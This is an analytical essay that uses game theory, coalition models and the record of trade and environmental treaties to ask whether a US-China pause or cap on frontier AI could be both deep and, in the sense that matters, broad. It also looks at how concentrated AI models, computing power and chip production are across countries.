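# Whether a US-China AI duopoly escapes the tradeoff between broad and deep agreements

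## The claim that two powers can do what many countries cannot

Scholars of international cooperation have described a pattern in which treaties that require more of each member tend to have fewer members. *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* (2020) treats this choice between "narrow-but-deep" and "broad-but-shallow" environmental treaties as well known.

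Artificial intelligence may be an exception to the tradeoff between broad and deep agreements. The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. A government that feared these systems could slow, cap or pause their development, or impose safety duties that delay it. If only two governments need to agree to such limits, they may avoid the problems of treaties with a hundred members. The economist Li Gan comes close to this claim in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), observing that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions.

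### Breadth and depth

The breadth of an agreement is how many of the relevant countries are members. Gilligan (2004) points out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that a treaty to clean up the Black Sea has no reason to include states that do not border it. An agreement between two countries is therefore as broad as it can be if only those two are relevant, and very narrow if twenty are.

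Depth is how far an agreement makes its members go beyond what each would do without it. This definition follows Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, and was meant for treaties that reduce something harmful, such as tariffs or pollution. A treaty that requires a ten percent cut in emissions has no depth for a country whose emissions were going to fall by ten percent anyway. Measuring depth therefore requires guessing what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest basing the guess on the situation at signing or the earlier trend, though they concede that both are crude.

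The Paris Agreement on climate change is broad but fairly shallow. Nearly every country belongs to it, but the flexibility that makes this possible also limits enforcement, as *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) notes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a deep agreement for AI, in which a coalition of states would restrict frontier research until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Barnett (2026) lists the main terms of such a regime in *The Closing Window*. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and restrict research that would let developers get around the limit. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, which *US and China should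 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes. That agreement is much shallower because it does not restrict the pace of development.

One explanation for why extra members might make an agreement shallower assumes that members choose a single limit by majority vote. If eleven states ranked by their willingness to cut pollution vote on a limit for everybody, the result is the limit preferred by the sixth state, because it is in the middle. If only the five most willing states join, the result is the limit preferred by the third state, which is tighter. Gilligan takes this model from a later article by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom and objects that it forces every member to adopt the same policy. When he lets each state accept a different target, the tradeoff disappears for a wide class of problems. His examples include the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting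 chemicals, which entered into force in 1989 with only twenty-nine states and the European Community, but these members accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the main chemicals.

The other explanation is that a country may prefer to stay outside an agreement and benefit from what its members achieve, whatever the voting rule.

### Why an agreement between states has to enforce itself

A law passed by a parliament binds even the districts that voted against it, but states can refuse to sign a treaty, or sign it and cheat. Since no international authority can compel them, Gilligan argues, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, which means that each member joins and complies out of its own interest.

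Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two models of such agreements and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. The difficulty is free-riding. If other countries cut their pollution, a country gets cleaner air whether or not it cuts its own, so it does best by leaving the cuts to them. Signatories face the same temptation and, as Barrett stresses, can withdraw at any time.

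The treaties that great powers have signed reflect this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and finds that their exit provisions mostly deal with states that want to leave early. For an AI agreement, it pessimistically assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Material penalties would then matter little, and countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

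Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, but this is weak evidence about how they would treat a demanding one. States choose which treaties to sign, and most of those treaties require only modest departures from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues make this point against some scholars who infer from high compliance that enforcement hardly matters. They compare states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

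### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

The standard model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Applied to AI, with illustrative payoffs, it looks like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 1 for each | -1 for the United States, 2 for China |
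| United States races | 2 for the United States, -1 for China | 0 for each |

If China holds back, the United States gets 1 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets -1 by holding back and 0 by racing. Racing is better by one point in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 0 when each could have had 1 if both held back.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a version of this reasoning on September 8, 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Taken literally, though, his remark describes what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which a government races only because it expects the other to race. This is milder than the prisoner's dilemma in the table, where the United States would want to race even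 if China paused. Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 0.5 would turn the table into a trust dilemma, because each side would then prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) as a trust dilemma and infers that a treaty between rational states would probably need no enforcement.

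If the payoff for mutual racing rises from 0 to 1.5, the game becomes a deadlock, in which both sides prefer racing to mutual restraint and have nothing to negotiate about. The round-by-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have the same structure. Mutual safety has the higher payoff in that game only if the players also count the risk that builds up from unsafe development over the whole race, and only if that risk can exceed about 13 percent.

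So which game the two governments are in depends partly on how dangerous they believe AI is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each either race or pause. As the perceived cost of losing control of AI rises relative to the prize for winning, the stable outcome shifts from a race, to one that depends on whether the states trust each other, to a pause that both want. The prisoner's dilemma is still a better test of a hopeful claim than the trust dilemma, because in it restraint has to hold even though each side is always tempted to cheat.

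Repetition can sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments choose between racing and holding back with each new budget and each generation of models, and each government can base its next choice on the other's last one. Suppose both adopt the rule "hold back until the other races, then race forever". A government that cheats gets 2 points instead of 1 in that round, then 0 instead of 1 in every later round.

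Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, the weight from 0 to 1 that a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With a weight of one half, the points lost in later rounds count as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which adds up to one point, so the cheater breaks even. With any higher weight, cheating loses more than it gains, and two self-interested players can keep holding back indefinitely.

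The discount factor reflects both ordinary impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. For impatience, Downs and colleagues use 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent. If a player with that discount factor also sees an even chance that the race will end before the next round, the factor falls to about 0.48, and restraint collapses in this game.

The table treats restraint as all or nothing, so it cannot show how deep an agreement goes. Downs and colleagues model depth using two states that cut tariffs. As the cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so deeper agreements need longer punishments. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. These figures depend on one set of assumed payoffs and have no direct bearing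 on AI, but they show that even two quite patient players can face a limit on how deep an agreement they can enforce.

### What AI shares with emissions, and what it does not

Restraining AI resembles cutting emissions because the risk is shared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that the developer collects the benefits of more capable AI while catastrophic risks fall on everybody. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride, since a safer pace elsewhere protects it whether or not it slows down itself.

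AI and climate change differ at least as much as they resemble each other. A state that gets far enough ahead in AI might gain a lasting military or economic advantage over its rival, while emitting the most greenhouse gas brings no such advantage. A country that holds back alone on AI can therefore lose its position as well as money. Secrecy is also easier with AI, since software is simple to copy and, as Barnett notes, states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centers that hold AI chips. AI also changes quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Gan captures the combined danger with the response window, the time a country has to detect and answer a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. In his model, the window shrinks during a pause because the stock of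 chips keeps growing.

### The argument in five premises

The case for a two-power exception needs the following to be true.

1. The pessimistic results about treaties come from the assumption of many similar countries.
2. Restraint of frontier AI needs only two countries.
3. Two players who meet repeatedly can sustain deep restraint.
4. The two can agree on terms.
5. Other countries cannot undo the bargain, or the two can bring them in without weakening it.

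If all five hold, the United States and China could reach an agreement that is both deep and, in the sense that matters, broad. Each can hold to a degree, and if they hold only in part, a shallower agreement would still be possible.

The pessimistic models assume many similar countries. If they do not cover a world with two unequal powers, they are no reason to expect either failure or success there. The argument that two powers could succeed therefore needs separate support.

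The assumption that two countries are enough is often made for convenience. Roussel and colleagues defend it in a footnote, on the grounds that few places have the computing infrastructure and talent that superintelligence would require. Finke instead starts from a scenario in which the NATO members and China all sign, and some states outside the agreement still have a smaller but real capacity to develop frontier AI.

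The most careful support from repeated play comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026). Two firms each choose how fast to advance, and whenever the leader gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but there is one in which tied rivals pace themselves to safety research. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Patience makes pacing easier to sustain, and hidden capabilities make it harder. The model is about profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might carry over to the United States and China. If they do, having only two players does little to determine whether they cooperate, since the same pair races or paces depending on how dangerous the technology is and how much each can see of the other's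 capabilities.

Agreeing on terms is a separate problem, because two governments can both prefer some deal to none and still want different deals. Washington accuses Chinese laboratories of copying American models, and Beijing regards American chip export controls as an attempt to hold it back. The Center for American Progress plausibly argues that mutual self-interest would be enough to start serious talks without trust, but the two sides would still have to agree on terms.

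The last premise is in some tension with the hope for depth. In Finke's example, a signatory would leave the agreement because an outsider that had been far behind acquired enough chips to train at the agreed limit. This becomes easier the longer the limit stays fixed. A pause that works keeps the two leaders from advancing while others get closer, so the number of relevant countries could grow during the agreement. A two-member agreement that was broad when signed might therefore be narrow some years later.

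## Why treaties among many similar countries stay small or shallow

Much of the economic pessimism about large treaties comes from coalition models, in which each country decides whether to join an agreement and the members then decide together how much to do. The simplest version has N identical countries. Each chooses an amount of restraint, q, and Q stands for the total across all countries. A country's payoff is

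Q − q²/2

One unit of restraint by any country gives one point to every country, inside or outside the agreement. Only the country that holds back loses points for doing so, and the loss rises quickly, from half a point for one unit to 2 points for two units and 50 points for ten. The countries play once, so none of them can punish a departure in a later round.

### How many countries stay in

A country acting alone gains one point from each extra unit of its own restraint. Once its restraint reaches q, each further unit loses it about q points, so it stops at q = 1. If k countries form a coalition and choose what is best for the group, each extra unit of a member's restraint is worth k points to the group, so every member goes up to q = k. Countries outside the coalition still stop at q = 1.

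Suppose a member of the coalition considers leaving and expects the remaining members to choose again what is best for the smaller group.

- If it stays, it gets N − k + k²/2.
- If it leaves, it gets (k − 1)² + (N − k + 1) − 1/2.

A member's payoff from staying minus its payoff from leaving is −(k − 1)(k − 3)/2, where k is the number of countries in the coalition. A member of a two-country coalition gains half a point by staying. A member of a three-country coalition is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it stays. In any larger coalition, members do better by leaving, so no coalition above three is stable. The gain from leaving is 1.5 points in a coalition of four and 31.5 in a coalition of ten. The limit does not depend on N, the total number of countries, so it is the same in a world of five countries as in a world of two hundred.

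Treaties among many similar countries stay small or shallow because the savings from leaving grow faster with coalition size than the losses. A country that leaves a coalition of k loses 2(k − 1) points of benefit. Half of that loss comes from its own reduced restraint, and half from the k − 1 remaining members each easing off by one unit. The country also saves (k − 1)(k + 1)/2 points of cost. The savings equal the losses at k = 3 and exceed them in larger coalitions.

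With a hundred countries, each gets 99.5 points if nobody cooperates. If all hundred cooperate fully, each restrains itself by 100 units and gets 5,000 points, but a country that left this agreement would get 9,801.5. The three-country coalition that survives gives its members 101.5 points each and the ninety-seven outsiders 105.5 each. Across all countries, it adds 588 points, about 0.1 percent of the 490,050 that full cooperation would add.

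### Why two countries are different

With N = 2, each country restrains itself by 2 units under the full agreement and gets 2 points. If one leaves, the other has no partner, so each restrains itself by only 1 unit and gets 1.5 points. Neither wants to leave, and since there are no outsiders, the agreement achieves the whole possible gain.

A hundred-country treaty would survive one departure. The other ninety-nine countries would get 4,901.5 points each by carrying on and only 99.5 by giving up, so they cannot credibly threaten to end the treaty if a country leaves. In a two-country treaty the threat is credible, because a country has no reason to keep up its half of the bargain after the other has openly abandoned it.

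This supports the first premise of the case for a two-power exception, but three identical countries can also just reach full cooperation in this model. With four or more, full cooperation fails, and the failure gets worse as more countries stay outside the coalition. These numbers would change if the countries were unequal.

The model also leaves out much that matters for AI. It assumes that countries which sign will comply, and that a country which wants out says so before the others choose their level of restraint. If one of the two signs, promises 2 units and secretly delivers 1, it gets 2.5 points and the other gets 1, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again with different numbers. The model therefore shows that two countries have no reason to withdraw openly from a full agreement, but not whether they would cheat on it. A deserter in the model also gains only a lighter burden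 of restraint, whereas a state that deserted an AI agreement might hope for a decisive lead.

### Asking for less

Members in this model always maximize their joint welfare. Finus (2004) observes that models of environmental treaties normally make this assumption, which produces ambitious targets and a strong temptation to free-ride. Perhaps more countries would stay if the treaty required less.

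Let members restrain themselves by only a fraction a of the jointly best level, so that each of k members chooses ak units instead of k. If all N countries join, each gets aN² − a²N²/2. If one leaves, the remaining members apply the same fraction to their smaller group, and the leaver gets a(N − 1)² + 1/2. The treaty is stable if the first payoff is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

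a(2N − 1) − a²N²/2 − 1/2 ≥ 0

Solving this for a gives the deepest treaty that every country will stay in. The table compares it with the best stable coalition when members insist on the jointly best level. The figures are calculated from the payoff formula, not taken from published studies.

| Countries | Jointly best restraint per country | Share of possible gain if members insist on the best level | Deepest treaty that all will stay in (restraint per country) | Share of possible gain from that treaty |
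|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 67% | about 3.2 | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 12% | about 3.5 | 48% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1% | about 3.7 | 5% |

With a hundred countries, the modest treaty that all of them join achieves about forty-five times as much as the ambitious treaty among three, but still only about 5 percent of the possible gain.

As a treaty gets broader, the restraint each country will accept rises slightly from 3 but never passes 3.73. The amount that would be best for everybody keeps rising, because each country's restraint benefits more countries. A universal treaty among a hundred countries is shallow in this model because members do less than 4 percent of what would be worth doing, though each does slightly more than a member of the three-country coalition.

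If a treaty fixes the share of the jointly best level that members must deliver, it can keep more members only by requiring less of each. In a world of 100 countries, a treaty that requires the full level keeps 3 members. One that requires half can keep 6, a quarter 14, and a tenth 36.

With two countries, the ceiling is about 2.6 units each, but they only want 2, so it doesn't affect them. It starts to matter when there are four countries.

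Even the modest treaties last only because the remaining members reduce their restraint a little when a country leaves. If the treaty fixed each member's restraint and the others kept to it regardless of departures, a country that left would lose only the benefit of its own extra effort. No level of restraint above 1, the amount each country would choose anyway, would then be stable. An agreement needs some way for one country's exit to reduce what the others do, and a two-country agreement has one automatically because either country's exit ends it.

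Published work reaches similar conclusions. *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) shows that modest targets can raise participation enough to make a treaty more successful overall, although it still falls short of the best possible outcome. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) loosens the usual assumption about countries' rationality, then looks for the treaty that gives them the highest total payoff if all of them take part. Countries often do better with this treaty than with one that only some of them join, and Barrett uses the result to explain when a "broad but shallow" treaty is preferable to a "narrow but deep" one. His stability test is weaker than the one used for the table, so his treaties are not directly comparable with those in the table.

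### Barrett's larger coalitions

A limit of three members looks too strict, since many environmental treaties have far more. In one of the two models in Barrett's 1994 paper, stable coalitions can be much larger. Signatories choose their cuts first in this model, and outsiders respond. Each further cut in pollution also brings less benefit as total cuts increase, so outsiders cut less when signatories cut more.

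A large coalition can be stable when cutting pollution is so cheap that countries would do most of it without a treaty. Suppose that a hundred countries each emit one unit of pollution, that each country's benefit from total cuts of Q is (100Q − Q²/2)/100, and that its own cut of q costs it q²/200. Without a treaty, each country would cut its emissions by 99 percent. A treaty with fifty-one signatories is stable, and under it members cut their emissions by 99.98 percent and outsiders by about 98 percent.

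Just over half the world has signed, but the treaty achieves only about 2 percent of what full cooperation could add. Full cooperation would raise each country's payoff by about 0.01 percent, from 49.990 to 49.995. In this model, large coalitions form when full cooperation would add little.

Economists who later solved this kind of model exactly found that, for some numbers of signatories, the formulas imply that countries cut more pollution than they emit. With fifty-two signatories in the example above, each would have to cut 1.02 units while emitting only 1. When the economists considered only cases in which this never happens, no stable agreement had more than four members. A less restrictive fix is to cap each country's cut at its actual emissions, and in the example this keeps the agreement with fifty-one signatories stable. The two sides therefore disagree about whether large stable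 treaties exist in the model, but neither has found large treaties that achieve much.

VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* sums up Barrett's prediction as a choice between many signatories who promise very little and a few who promise a lot. This is a fair summary of the many-country case, but in the model above, the few who promise a lot achieve very little when there are a hundred countries, because ninety-seven of them are outside the treaty. A narrow, deep treaty is worth having only if it covers most of the countries that matter, and two or three countries can do this only if no others matter.

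### When everybody has to follow the same rule

In political science, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reached a similar conclusion in 1996, when they argued that governments often get wide participation by removing the demanding parts of a treaty. Their example was the plan to protect the Mediterranean, which reached consensus by leaving out any meaningful restriction on dumping and any way to enforce the rest. They called the result "an embarrassing failure", in a passage that Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues quote at length in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*

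In a 1998 article, the three advised starting an organization with a few committed states and admitting others later. They claimed that it would end up deeper than one that starts with everybody. Their argument used the model in which members vote on one limit for all.

Gilligan shows that this argument doesn't require voting. He describes another model, by London, Slantchev and Stone, in which a dominant state proposes what everyone should contribute and nobody votes. Small states are unwilling to contribute as high a share of their income as large ones, so the dominant state may prefer to leave some of them out. Both models assume that every member accepts the same obligation.

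Under that assumption, the two most willing states in the voting model's five-member treaty already pollute less than the common limit allows, so they could increase their pollution up to the limit and still comply.

### Gilligan's proof

Gilligan replaces the single obligation with bargaining over a separate limit for each state. His game runs as follows.

1. Chance picks one state to make a proposal. It names the states it wants in the treaty and the limit that each would have to meet.
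2. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round, and chance picks a proposer again.
3. Once every invited state has accepted, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If one cheats, the others go back to polluting as they like for a fixed number of periods, then return to the treaty.

The proposer wants the other states to cut as much as possible while still signing and complying, so it offers each one just enough to keep it in. If a reluctant state joins and agrees to a small cut, the others gain from that cut and now get more from the treaty than they need to stay. The proposer can then ask them for larger cuts, which benefit the other members in turn and make room for further cuts. Adding a member therefore never loosens the limits on the states the proposer invites.

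One of his examples has five states. Without a treaty, four would each choose 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would choose 2, for a total of 6.

| | Proposer | Each of the three other willing states | Reluctant state | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |
| Treaty without the reluctant state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 3.47 |

Under the full treaty, the reluctant state keeps about two-thirds of its pollution, and the three willing states other than the proposer cut theirs to about a tenth. Leaving the reluctant state out makes the treaty narrower, and those three states also cut less. Only the proposer cuts more in that case, and only slightly.

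The proof depends on the rule that one refusal blocks the whole treaty for that round. In the example, the reluctant state would do better outside a treaty among the other four (a payoff of −0.55) than as a member (−0.74). It signs only because, if it refuses, the others go on polluting freely while the talks continue. Gilligan admits this limitation. Real treaties usually need a substantial number of ratifications before they take effect, but rarely all of them.

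The same rule would remove the pessimistic result from the coalition model. If an agreement among N countries took effect only when all of them had joined, each would choose between N²/2 points with the treaty and N − 1/2 without it, so every country would sign, however many there were. Gilligan has therefore shown that differences in willingness need not make a broad treaty shallow, but not that countries will refrain from free-riding, because the rules of his game give them no chance to.

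A US-China agreement automatically meets Gilligan's condition, because no treaty is possible if either country refuses. This is a better reason for optimism than the number of voters or the similarity of their preferences.

Gilligan's result doesn't apply to every kind of agreement. In the same game, if all members must accept an identical limit, it's easy to construct cases where no treaty can include everybody and the least willing states have to be left out. He points to the European monetary union, which has a single money supply and imposed strict conditions on entry. A cap on the size of AI training runs, like the one Barnett describes, would also be a single limit. Any member that wanted a higher cap would be pushing to raise it for everybody. Quotas on AI chips could differ by country, which would leave more room for Gilligan's solution.

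### What the treaty record shows

The theories disagree about how breadth and depth are related, and two groups of researchers have tested the relationship with data on actual agreements.

Bernauer and colleagues examined 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. They recorded which of these features each text included: numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement, a procedure for settling disputes, financial or technical assistance, and a secretariat. They then compared how many countries had ratified each treaty by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open.

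The researchers expected targets, monitoring and enforcement to discourage countries from joining. Treaties with numerical targets did have about 30 percent fewer ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement made no detectable difference. Treaties that offered assistance to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many ratifications, and those with a dispute procedure had about 29 percent more. Unexpectedly, treaties with their own secretariat had about a third fewer ratifications, and the researchers suggest that these treaties may be more ambitious in other ways. They found little support for a general tradeoff between depth and participation.

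Bernauer and colleagues give this conclusion more weight than it deserves. Whether a treaty's text contains a target is a poor measure of depth, because a precise target can be very easy to meet. They acknowledge a similar problem with enforcement, since the provisions in environmental treaties may be too weak to deter anyone.

The measure of participation has a similar problem, because it counts every ratification equally. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases has 109 ratifications in the data, well above the 64 that the statistical model predicts, but the United States, the largest emitter at the time of the negotiations, never ratified it. Measured by the share of relevant countries, Kyoto was much narrower than its membership suggests.

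The data also cover only treaties that governments concluded. If negotiators weaken a treaty in advance to attract members, or if talks on the hardest problems collapse, the tradeoff has already affected the outcome before any country ratifies. Bernauer and colleagues raise this possibility and think it may lead them to underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries.

One of their results fits the coalition model well. Treaties that protect resources shared between countries had about 45 percent fewer ratifications than treaties that protect domestic ones, such as local wildlife, which they had expected because of free-riding.

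*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) tests a different version of the claim, that an organization gets shallower as it admits more members over time. It studies the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which took effect in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. Studying trade lets researchers estimate depth directly. The paper compares trade between two members with the amount expected from the countries' other characteristics, and treats the difference as the organization's effect.

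Their main analysis uses about 681,000 yearly observations of one country's imports from another between 1948 and 2012. With ten members in 1948, the GATT raised trade between members by roughly 20 percent, more than twice its average effect over its lifetime. By around 1964, when it had about sixty members, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The WTO's effect was also largest at the start, in 1995, when it had 98 members, and was statistically insignificant by 2005, when it had about 148. Bearce and Eldredge report the same decline in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a later journal version of the paper.

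The evidence that an agreement's effect on trade shrinks as membership grows is stronger for the WTO than for the GATT. When Bearce and colleagues use a stricter method that also counts pairs of countries with no trade, the WTO has a positive effect up to about 125 members, but the GATT has none at any size. With a less strict method, the GATT's effect shrinks as membership grows but never disappears.

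It is also hard to attribute the decline to the number of members, because in any given year that number is the same for every pair of countries inside the organization. The test therefore measures, in effect, whether membership mattered less in later years. It controls for each country's own changes over time, but the results would look much the same if membership became less valuable for another reason, such as governments having already made the easy tariff cuts.

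Their explanation also has little to do with free-riding. Both organizations worked by consensus, so each additional member was another government that could block a new agreement. Under the GATT, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Members could also replace the tariffs they had given up with other barriers that the organization had not prohibited.

If this explanation is right, the tradeoff depends on how many governments have a veto and how they use it. The talks that created the WTO lasted more than eight years and ended with what one political scientist, quoted by Bearce and colleagues, called the "raw use of power" by the United States and the European Community. The largest members deepened the organization even though it had about a hundred others.

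Large members can also weaken a treaty's enforcement. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, needs three judges to take a case. The United States blocked appointments under both the Obama and Trump administrations, and by December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear new appeals.

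## Whether frontier AI has only two players

In the coalition model, two or three identical countries cooperate fully but four do not, so the case for a two-power exception depends on how many countries count as players. A country counts if its restraint would change the outcome and its refusal to join could spoil the agreement for the others.

A country can meet these conditions by developing the most capable models, by owning or hosting the computing power they need, or by controlling a step in making AI chips. Taiwan, for instance, develops no frontier models but makes almost all the leading chips.

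### The countries that develop the best models

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) makes the gap look much smaller, with the best American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a website where users compare two answers and vote for the better one. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the two scores as 1,503 and 1,464. A percentage means little on this scale because the zero point is arbitrary. If the ratings work as they do in chess, a 39-point gap means that users prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Ordinary questions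 are probably too easy to separate the best models. A joint US-UK assessment, also mentioned by Heffernan, found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from July 2026, well behind the latest American models in cyber capabilities.

Both comparisons leave out everybody else. Epoch AI's data include a French model, Mistral Medium 3, which scored about 135 in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 led with about 147. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 12-point gap equals about ten months of progress. Counting instead from September 2024, when an American model first passed 135, gives a lag of about eight months.

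On that evidence, France was only about four months behind China in May 2025, since the best Chinese models then scored about 139. But the uncertainty range for Mistral's score is wide, and its lower end is below the score of the first GPT-4 from March 2023. One model from 2025 also can't show where France stands now.

The evidence on other countries is thinner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts five notable models from South Korea in 2025, third after 50 from the United States and 30 from China, but it gives minor and leading models equal weight in this count. Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's estimates shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train notable models, with very little left for Europe, Japan and the Gulf states combined. Computing power is a poor guide to the lag in months, though, because Chinese developers have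 stayed fairly close to the lead with much less of it than American ones. Epoch AI reports an average lag only for China, so any figure in months for Korean, Japanese or Gulf models would be a guess.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* guesses that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, it guesses that the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years".

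That is longer than the eight to ten months between Mistral and the leaders, but the two figures measure different things, because Mistral could learn from the leaders while it trailed them. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States has about sixteen times as much computing power for training as China, which should give it a lead of about thirteen months. Chinese developers make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A country that trails by ten months with this kind of help might need far longer to catch up without it, which matters for how long a two-power pause could last.

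The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI's 2025 data list its Gemini models under both the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain could hamper the researchers there, but Google owns the company and could move the work. The British government probably couldn't undermine an agreement that Washington was willing to enforce on Google.

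### The countries that have the computing power

Computing power is more concentrated than model quality. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but its chips were weaker on average. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American data center.

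The ratio between the US and China is different for investment than for models. The Next Web (2026) takes both sets of figures from Stanford's index, and Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs for capital spending.

| Measure | United States | China | US-China ratio | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 | Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |
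| Notable models in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 to 1 | How capable each model is |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 | Chinese state funds |
| Projected capital spending by the largest technology firms in 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | 7.5 to 1 | Spending by smaller firms and governments |

CIW News' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* notes that Chinese state funds complicate the investment comparison, so the ratio of 23 to 1 is too high for total spending.

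Economists often turn shares like these into an "effective number" of players by squaring each share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. With 72 percent for the United States, 10 percent for China and the rest spread thinly, the result is about 1.9. That is weak evidence for a duopoly, because the formula also gives 1.9 if the United States has 72 percent and twenty-eight other countries have 1 percent each. The result mainly reflects how dominant the largest player is, and gives almost no information about whether there is a second major player.

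Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these chips make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, or about a third if one counts only clusters large enough to train frontier models. Epoch AI has traced some rented capacity to sites with Chinese tenants, and nearly all of it is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. An agreement that capped computing power inside China but ignored Johor would miss much of what Chinese laboratories use.

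Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered the country, so chips rented abroad are additional.

Europe and the rest of the world have small shares of global computing power, but they may not stay small. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 China will have about 15 percent, Europe 5 percent, and all other countries outside the United States 11 percent. Europe and those other countries would together have about as much as China.

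A small share of the world's AI computing power can also be large in absolute terms. Stanford HAI puts the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a country with 0.1% of it would have about 17,000. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5. That model scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. If an H100 manages about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in practice, 17,000 of them could repeat the training run in about four days.

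This means that computing power alone can't explain why there are only two leading countries. A country with 17,000 chips may still be unable to build Kimi K2.5, because the estimate leaves out experiments and failed attempts, and most countries lack researchers who know how to do the work. Barnett raises a similar concern about verification, since even if governments track most of the world's chips, the rest may be enough for a large secret training run.

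### The countries that make the chips

A few countries control steps in chip production that nobody else can quickly take over. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms supply important chemicals and equipment.

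Their restraint would matter because the stock of chips is growing fast. Stanford HAI finds that global AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of the computing power in use at the end of a year was added that year. If growth continued, a limit on new chips would therefore quickly cover most of the world's capacity, even if it missed every older chip.

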